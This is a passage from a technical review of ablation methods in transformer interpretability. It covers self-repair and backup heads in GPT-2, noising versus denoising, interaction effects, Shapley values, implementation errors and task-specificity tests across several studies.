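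The IOI heads fit this account fairly well. The backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. One head in GPT-2 medium contributed less when Rushing and Nanda added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. But the account does not cover everything. Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of repair for induction heads or previous-token heads, and one later layer can't easily redo a computation that needs several steps in order.

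Ordinary cancellation between layers may be another source of apparent self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. In OLMo 7B, the pattern appeared about a fifth of the way through training. Each layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Removing a layer should therefore leave the next one with less to cancel, which would look like self-repair.

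GPT-2 and the Phi models lacked this pattern, which Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link to dropout. GPT-2 still shows self-repair, so self-repair does not require this kind of cancellation. Models with and without dropout may compensate in different ways.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that compensation is not a reaction to damage at all. In their account, later components are always coupled to earlier ones, and an ablation merely reveals the coupling. They tested this on IOI by moving two name movers gradually from their normal output towards their output on a prompt with the names exchanged. They then fitted each later head's contribution $E$ with a line:

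$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$\lambda$ is 1 for the normal output, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for a full exchange. If a head responded only after the name movers failed, its contribution would stay level and then rise as $\lambda$ fell, while a fixed coupling would give a straight line. Seven of the ten heads in later layers fitted a line with a negative slope, so they contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened, although two known backups hardly responded. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope. On the true-or-false task in four larger models, 68 of 81 units had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

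These results are good evidence against heads switching on suddenly, but weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear. On the true-or-false task, a curve predicted the intermediate values better than a straight line did. A gradual response is also compatible with backup, because a head that normally contributes little but contributes more as the name movers weaken still helps to explain why the behaviour survives.

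### Conditional co-ablation

Backups are hard to find by ablating heads one at a time. Gong and colleagues show why with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed, let $a$ be a backup's activation, normally 1, and let the output be

$$q + (1 - q)\,a$$

When the primary heads are present, the output is 1 regardless of $a$. Neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing its activation affects the output, just as for an irrelevant component. Removing the primary heads makes the output equal to $a$, so it then depends entirely on the backup.

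Real backups in GPT-2 small behave similarly. Gong and colleagues compared the fall in logit difference from ablating heads together with the sum of the falls from ablating them singly:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Effect of joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven does almost twice as much damage as the single effects predict. Conditional co-ablation uses this difference to search for backups:

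1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how the logits change. Call this change $v_u$ for candidate $u$.
3. Ablate the whole primary set $S$ and record the new logits.
4. With $S$ still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change, $v_{u|S}$.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

To measure the size of a change $v$ in the logits, Gong and colleagues use

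$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2\right], \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. The measure ignores any change that shifts all logits equally, and gives more weight to likely tokens. The score is then

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(v_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(v_u)$$

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The score combines all the candidate's interactions with the primary set, without measuring them separately. Computing it does not require knowing the right answer.

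Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the 141 heads other than the primary name movers. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard attribution method applied only to the intact model scored 0.665, and ranking heads only by their effect after the primary heads were removed scored 0.758. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing each head's effect before and after that removal. However, only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight.

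Several controls support the result:

- **Different primary heads.** From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. With these as the primary set, the average AUC was only 0.40.
- **LayerNorm.** Holding LayerNorm's statistics fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result.
- **Depth.** All eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers alone, the AUC was still 0.909.
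- **Replacement value.** Zeros, means, values from other prompts and random noise gave AUCs between 0.941 and 0.974.

The benchmark somewhat favours methods of this kind, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Ranking heads by the growth in their direct effect, which is close to the original criterion, scored 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of likely backups from attention patterns and other measurements of the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list. But ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, which requires no ablation, scored 0.93 on the original list and 0.955 on the new one. Measurements of the intact model can thus clearly detect backups that tests of single heads miss.

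Finding the right heads also doesn't show that they perform the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the known backups were held and 0.27 for random heads. This confirms that the selected heads carry some of the repair. In a stricter test, they removed the primary heads along with either the selected heads or the known backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, only a little closer than the 1.24 for random heads. They call this a close match, but the gap is large given that removing all eleven known heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

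The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The growth score correlated positively with a head's measured share of the repair in eleven of twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.123 across the twelve. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they ablated a primary set of four induction heads together with ten more heads. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in every model. But heads chosen by a gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly more damage on average, and greater damage does not show that the chosen heads were backups. Only GPT-2 small on IOI has a documented list of backup heads to check against.

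The method also requires the experimenter to know the primary heads first. It can work with an incomplete set, reaching an AUC of 0.94 with just one of the three name movers, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.74. In a new model, researchers would often look for the primary heads by ablating components one at a time, but self-repair can hide them from that search too.

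## Interactions between components

Self-repair is one way the effect of removing a component can depend on what the other components are doing. When the effect varies this way, a single number may not describe it. It may be large in one state of the network and zero in another, and both measurements can be correct.

### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two patching experiments that test a component in different states of the network. Noising, which is the same as counterfactual ablation, starts from a run on the clean prompt and gives one component the activation it has on the corrupted prompt. This tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising restores one component's clean activation in a run on the corrupted prompt, which tests whether it is sufficient.

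Suppose a network's output depends on two components, $a$ and $b$, each of which outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the effect of patching $a$.

| Output | Clean run | Clean run, $a$ corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, $a$ restored | Effect by noising | Effect by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
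| $(a + b)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The maximum acts as an OR circuit and the minimum as an AND circuit, so the results reverse. The two experiments agree only for the average, where the effect of $a$ does not depend on $b$.

Heimersheim and Nanda also give a more concrete example, an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because each is necessary. Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean activation already reflects everything that came before it. An experimenter who only denoised single components would conclude that the neuron produces the answer by itself.

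### Pure effects and interactions

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the gap between noising and denoising from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to divide the effect of a treatment among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. Let $Y_{mr}$ be the model's score when the component is in state $m$ and everything that bypasses it is in state $r$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

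$$\text{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}, \qquad \text{PIE} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}$$

The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT):

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}$$

Noising therefore measures the pure effect plus the interaction, which is 0 = 1 + (−1) for the maximum and 1 = 0 + 1 for the minimum. The interaction is positive when the component adds more to the score with the rest of the model clean than with it corrupted, and negative when it adds less.

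Interactions like this are familiar in medicine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Averaging over both groups would hide these opposite effects.

The word "pure" in "pure indirect effect" (PIE) is slightly misleading, because the PIE is the component's effect when everything else is in its corrupted state, which is no more neutral than the clean state.

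### Why transformers have interactions

In a transformer, later layers receive only the sum of a component's output, $h$, and everything else in the residual stream, $r$. Patching the component changes $h$, but $r$ bypasses the component and keeps its original value. If later layers respond non-linearly to the sum, the effect of changing $h$ depends on $r$.

Suppose the later layers square the sum, and that $h$ and $r$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean run gives $(1 + 1)^2 = 4$ and the corrupted run gives 0. Corrupting the component in the clean run gives 1, as does restoring it in the corrupted run. The NIE is therefore 4 − 1 = 3, the PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is 3 − 1 = 2.

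Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for any smooth later computation,

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \, \bar{H} \, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in what bypasses it. The matrix $\bar{H}$ measures how curved the later computation is, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example, both changes are 1 and the second derivative of the square is 2, so the product is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

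The interaction is zero if changing the prompt does not affect the component, or does not affect what bypasses it. It is also zero if the later layers add the two effects, as a linear function would. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in a trained transformer, where every component has a bypass and the later layers contain several non-linear steps. Transformers compiled from programs are different, because they keep each variable in separate dimensions. In a benchmark of 129 such programs, 99 had practically no interaction for any component, so a circuit-finding method could do well on that benchmark and still fail on trained models.

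### How much the rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and by PIE. The two rankings were almost identical when the clean and corrupted prompts were very similar, as the formula predicts, but almost unrelated in some other cases.

| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
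| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 small | The first year now ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 XL | The first year now ends in 01 | 0.10 |

Using more similar prompts does not solve the problem. When the two prompts differ only by swapping the IOI names, both still repeat a name, so the activations of the heads that detect the repetition hardly change. Ranking heads by noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, whereas induction head 5.5 ranks second when the names are unrelated.

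The results for single heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, show what each measure misses. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three unrelated names.

| Head | Group | Pure effect (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising effect (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
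| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th when measured by noising, because the interaction cancels nearly 90% of that effect. Head 9.6 looks harmful when measured by noising, although restoring it in a corrupted run helps.

Denoising misses a different set of heads. Of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, only head 5.5 ranks in the top 26 by PIE, while all nine do by NIE. The likely reason is that these heads only help determine whether the name movers copy "Mary" or "John". The corrupted prompt contains neither name, so restoring the heads' signal gives the name movers nothing useful to copy.

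For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the PIE varies so much across prompts that its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Ablating a circuit and ablating everything

When an experimenter ablates several components together, they can also interact with one another. For two components or groups, $A$ and $B$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction (xINT) as the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain:

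$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = \text{NIE}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

The cross-interaction of $A$ and $B$ is the effect of ablating both minus the effects of ablating each alone. It equals the change in the effect of ablating $A$ once $B$ is gone. Redundant components therefore have a positive cross-interaction, although their individual interactions are negative. For the maximum of two inputs, ablating either input has an effect of 0 and ablating both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For larger sets, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus a term for every subset of two or more components. With 26 heads, there are about 67 million such subsets.

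One such interaction explains a strange result on IOI. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The smaller ablation did more harm on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The following sum explains the averages:

| Ablation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads alone | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads alone | 1.44 |
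| Sum of the separate effects | 6.19 |
| Cross-interaction | −2.52 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 (allowing for rounding) |

Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated. Removing the circuit therefore changes the other heads' effect from favoring the correct name to favoring the wrong one.

The result is less surprising given what each ablation leaves intact. If every head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt with unrelated names, no information about Mary or John can reach the last token. Nothing then favors either name, so the logit difference should be close to zero. If only the circuit is ablated, the other heads either keep their clean outputs or respond to a mixture of clean and corrupted signals, which pushes the logit difference below zero. Both figures are correct, but the larger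 one does not mean that the circuit contributes more than the whole model.

This also affects how to interpret circuit faithfulness. The circuit stays intact during a faithfulness test, so the test captures the 1.44 but not the reversal.

### Backup heads that do not respond

Cross-interactions also complicate the claim that the backup name movers take over when the name movers are ablated. The four backups that resemble the name movers even in the intact model all have negative interactions, as redundant heads should. If they took over, ablating the three name movers should increase the effect of ablating these backups. For three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), that effect changed by no more than 0.02.

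Other heads in the group did respond. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The changes across all eight heads total 1.06, and 0.60 of that comes from head 11.2, which is not one of the four and normally favours the wrong name.

These results do not necessarily contradict the original finding. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect on the logits, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the full effect of ablating each one, including any compensation by later components. The two teams also used different replacement values. Still, a head's resemblance to a name mover, or the sign of its own interaction, poorly predicts whether it acts as a backup. To determine that, researchers need to ablate components jointly, as in conditional co-ablation.

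### Averaging over many joint ablations

If a component's effect depends on which others are present, one response is to average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value does this. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For a network with a set $N$ of $n$ components, the value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

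where $V(S)$ is the network's performance with only the components in $S$ intact. Equivalently, an experimenter could restore the components one at a time in every possible order and average the improvement that came with component $i$.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) apply the Shapley value to image classifiers. They show that it is the only way to divide a network's performance among its components that meets these conditions: a component that never affects performance gets zero, interchangeable components get equal values, and a component's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each.

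Neuroscientists had adopted the idea earlier. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions were adequate for studying even simple neuronal systems, and *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced a Shapley method for analysing multiple lesions. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used it to reanalyse experiments on how a roundworm finds chemicals that attract it. Researchers had used a laser to destroy combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons, but had tested only 31 of the 256 possible combinations. Kaufman and colleagues predicted the rest with a statistical model that explained 65–80% of the variance. The pair called ASE contributed most for every chemical, while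 the pair called ASH had a negative Shapley value. The method is still in use, for example in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, which applies it to 150 areas of the human brain.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network of 19 neurons that played the game Space Invaders. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, but removing neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no damage.

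Neuron 0 stood for the action "do nothing", and its connection to itself kept its activity low. Without that connection, an input from another neuron overactivated it, and the network did nothing too often. Cutting that input as well restored performance, much as a second lesion restores orienting in cats. The input had a large negative Shapley value because it reduced performance in lesion combinations that removed the self-connection, although single lesions had made it look unimportant.

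**Computation.** The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so computing exact values is feasible only for very small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses exact values to divide an attention head's importance among its three inputs (query, key and value), which requires only eight combinations. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, so they had to estimate the values by removing filters in random orders. To save time, they stopped each sequence of removals once the network was too damaged to work, and they concentrated on filters that might be among the top 100. The calculation still took about 45 million runs of the network, or 21 hours on 100 machines.

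Removing the ten filters with the highest values in the resulting ranking lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. For the individual classes tested, removing high-value filters also did more damage than removing the filters that had mattered most when ablated alone.

For language models, researchers have tried approximations that need less computation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama from interactions between pairs, and finds the most important heads in the middle layers. A pairwise estimate cannot fully capture the effect of three or more heads that matter only together. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, train decision trees to predict a model's output from which parts are masked, and extract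 the strongest interactions from the trees. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in deeper layers. By accounting for interactions, they could also remove more heads than with a method that only added up separate effects.

Shapley values split each joint contribution equally among the components involved, so they cannot distinguish a backup from an essential partner. In the earlier toy example, $a$ has a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the output is the maximum, the minimum or the average of $a$ and $b$. With only two players, the Shapley value is also the midpoint of the noising and denoising effects. If head 9.9 is one player and everything that bypasses it is the other, the head's Shapley value is (0.294 + 2.575)/2, or 1.43, which is not its effect in either experiment.

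Most of the combinations in the average also leave the network far from normal operation. Inception-v3 stopped working after Ghorbani and Zou removed about 10% of its filters at random, so for most of each ordering they were adding filters to a network that could not classify anything. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that Shapley values do not reveal mechanisms. They needed a separate analysis of pairs to find the interaction between the two connections to neuron 0, and recordings of the neurons' activity to explain it.

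### Interactions as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should study interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. An interaction can show that a component's role depends on the prompt, or that ranking components one at a time will miss part of the mechanism. For example, earlier work on the year-completion task described GPT-2 small's early MLP blocks as a chain in which most blocks rely on those before them. In a simple chain, ablating one block should make the next one matter less. But ablating the blocks in layers 1 and 2 lowered the score by 0.37 and 0.52 separately and by 1.11 together, more than the sum of the two, which suggests that their functions overlap.

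Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections. They search for a circuit once with each method. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both find it, meaning that the effects of such connections add. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, OR connections into the same component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. Combining the searches also made the circuits more consistent between runs, since noising alone may keep either of two redundant connections. However, the labels depend on where each search stops, so if one circuit is much larger than the other, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled.

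Some relationships do not fit these categories. Negative name mover head 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but it lowers it by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is ablated. When the three name movers are ablated instead, head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 0.27.

Measuring a component's interaction takes only one more patched run than noising alone, which is a good reason to report both effects, especially when the two prompts differ a lot. But the result does not identify which other components are responsible, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to find them. They could interpret the IOI interactions because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by function. In a network whose functions are spread across many components, each interaction would mix several relationships and be much harder to explain.

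## Measures, controls and task specificity

An ablation result can mislead because of flaws in the experiment, rather than because of how the network works. The code may remove the wrong thing, the score may not reflect the damage, or the experimenter may have left out a comparison that would have changed the conclusion.

### Zeroing after the heads are mixed

Each attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers. The attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. If $z_h$ is head $h$'s output and $W_h$ is the part of the matrix that reads it, the block adds

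$$W_0 z_0 + W_1 z_1 + \dots + W_{11} z_{11}$$

Setting $z_0$ to zero ablates head 0 by removing its term from the sum. Code can easily zero the first 64 numbers of the block's finished output by mistake, but each of those numbers is a mixture of all 12 heads.

Suppose a block has two heads, which output 3 and 1, and its matrix produces their sum and difference, (4, 2). Ablating the first head leaves (1, −1), which is the second head's contribution. Zeroing the first number of the block's output instead leaves (0, 2), which still depends on both heads.

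This error is why the two sets of importance scores in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* were almost uncorrelated. Juli Huang found the error in existing code and measured its effect on a copying task. GPT-2 small was given four random words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the two top-five lists again had no heads in common.

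The faulty code still runs, damages the model and produces a ranking, so experimenters need to test the intervention itself. Huang's code checks that it zeroes only the chosen head's numbers before the mixing step, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. An experimenter who used addition as a comparison task would find that ablating the copying heads did not lower addition accuracy, and might wrongly conclude that those heads were specific to copying.

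A similar problem occurs near the top of the scale. The model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right word from 90% to 60%, that word is still the most probable, so accuracy does not change.

Huang's remedy was to score the log-probability of the right answer, adding up the logarithms for all its tokens:

$$\sum_t \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

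The fall from 90% to 60% lowers this score by 0.41 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers it by 2.3 nats, although accuracy is zero at both probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged −0.83 on copying, a typical probability of about 44%, and −7.44 on addition, a typical probability of about 0.06%.

Ablation also has little room to lower a model's accuracy when the model already performs at chance. In one of Li and Subramani's tests, Gemma 2 2B correctly evaluated only about half of the true-or-false expressions, and ablating its circuit for the task did almost no additional harm.

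### Comparing with other heads

If an experimenter ranks 144 heads on some prompts and then reports the effect of the top five on the same prompts, part of that effect will be luck. Huang therefore chose the five heads using half of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. The ranking hardly changed between the halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

Removing any head might do some harm, so Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads for comparison, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. The second comparison matters because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage can affect all later layers.

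| Heads, each ablated alone | Average fall in log-probability on copying | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the random sets matched the selected heads. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is

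$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

which here is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The selected heads clearly matter for copying.

It is less clear whether the heads matter specifically for copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers to the addition problems, by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the effects on the two tasks, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets, but the result was not convincing (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274), while the effect on copying persisted. In DistilGPT2 the heads passed the test for specificity, with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001), but Huang did not repeat that run with more prompts.

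Subtracting one drop from the other also assumes that a drop of one nat means the same thing on both tasks. A model that gives the right sum a probability of 0.06% is not really doing addition, and losing a quarter of that probability is hard to interpret. A task that the model can do, though not perfectly, would be a better comparison.

The selected heads also include none of the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, although induction heads are known for copying repeated sequences. Huang used only zero ablation, which may exaggerate the importance of early heads that supply something every task needs. The controls rule out luck and the general effect of removing heads from those layers, but they don't rule out this possible exaggeration.

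### The size of the ablated unit

Li and Subramani ran a much larger test of specificity. The six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ran each experiment twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

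1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every unit's importance and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these.
3. They measured reuse, which is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
4. They zeroed each task's circuit and measured the fall in accuracy on 200 new prompts for every task.

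Two methods were used to estimate each unit's importance, because patching every unit separately would have taken too long. Both multiply the difference between a unit's activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that unit. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over five steps between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) changes the rules for computing the gradient.

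If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ among $n$ tasks is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that other tasks' circuits matter to $A$ as much as its own does.

| Units | Importance estimate | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
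| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were therefore consistent but not specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features did not have both properties either. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, although they contained about a tenth as many units.

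The larger units have low specificity partly because there are so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, its circuit for addition consisted of about 24 of those 26. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks is unlikely to do anything well. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set containing the same numbers of heads and blocks, but a full match is impossible here because only about two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit.

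They also ran a stricter test that depends less on this. For each task, they kept only the units that appeared in every prompt's circuit. They then compared the tasks in pairs and ablated the units that belonged to one task but not the other. For most tasks, ablating these exclusive units harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25%. So the lack of specificity is not just a result of ablating too much, though some tasks have parts of their own.

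The role of the shared parts is less clear. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that these components do general work that every task relies on. They add that such sharing may be useful to the model, and that researchers may be wrong to expect each task to have separate machinery.

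For the same task, the two importance estimates produced circuits of heads and blocks with an average overlap of just 0.23, where 0 means no units in common and 1 means identical circuits. The EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of estimate therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Ablating the RelP circuits removed only 11% of the model's original accuracy beyond what ablating the random sets removed, compared with 56% for the EAP-IG circuits, so the RelP specificity gap of 5.4 points is a difference between fairly small effects.

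### Domain-specific neurons in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports quite different results. Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, sorted into four domains that correspond to networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated importance and replaced their activations with those from a matched prompt that had a different answer. They then measured accuracy on every other task. It fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from different domains.

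The separation was clearest for language and formal reasoning. Ablating social-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average also gives considerable weight to near-duplicates, since nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic problems in various formats.

When Li and Subramani ablated neurons, they also found that removing a task's own circuit damaged it much more than removing another task's circuit. When they ablated heads and MLP blocks, however, removing one task's circuit harmed the other tasks just as much. An MLP block in these models contains thousands of neurons, so a block can be essential to every task even if each task depends on different neurons inside it.

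The amount removed matters as well. Han and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with smaller and larger sets of neurons:

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

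The neurons most important to a task are also the most specific to it, and including less important ones adds neurons that many tasks share. A claim about whether a model's functions are separate therefore means little unless it specifies the size and number of the units removed.

Two studies still disagree about whether arithmetic and logic share neurons. Han and colleagues count them as the same domain and report that formal tasks share neurons. Li and Subramani, whose tasks included addition and logic, found almost no overlap between the neuron circuits of any two tasks except the two sets of science questions. Model size could explain the difference. Li and Subramani's models had at most 4 billion parameters, and some were poor at logic, so those may barely have had a circuit for it. Running both procedures on the same model would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

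Han and colleagues also did not test whether the same neurons matter from one prompt to the next. They added up importance scores over all of a task's prompts before choosing the top neurons, so a neuron that matters a great deal on a few prompts can rank as high as one that matters a little on all of them. Their results are therefore compatible with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found.

### Double dissociation

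If ablating a part harms task X but not task Y, the part may be specific to X, but X may also just be harder, so any damage affects it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second case in which damage to a different part harms Y but not X. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty cannot explain, because damage to either part would then harm X more. Medler et al. (2005) give the classic example. Broca's patients, with damage in the left frontal lobe, could understand speech fairly well but not produce it. Wernicke's patients, with damage in the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little.

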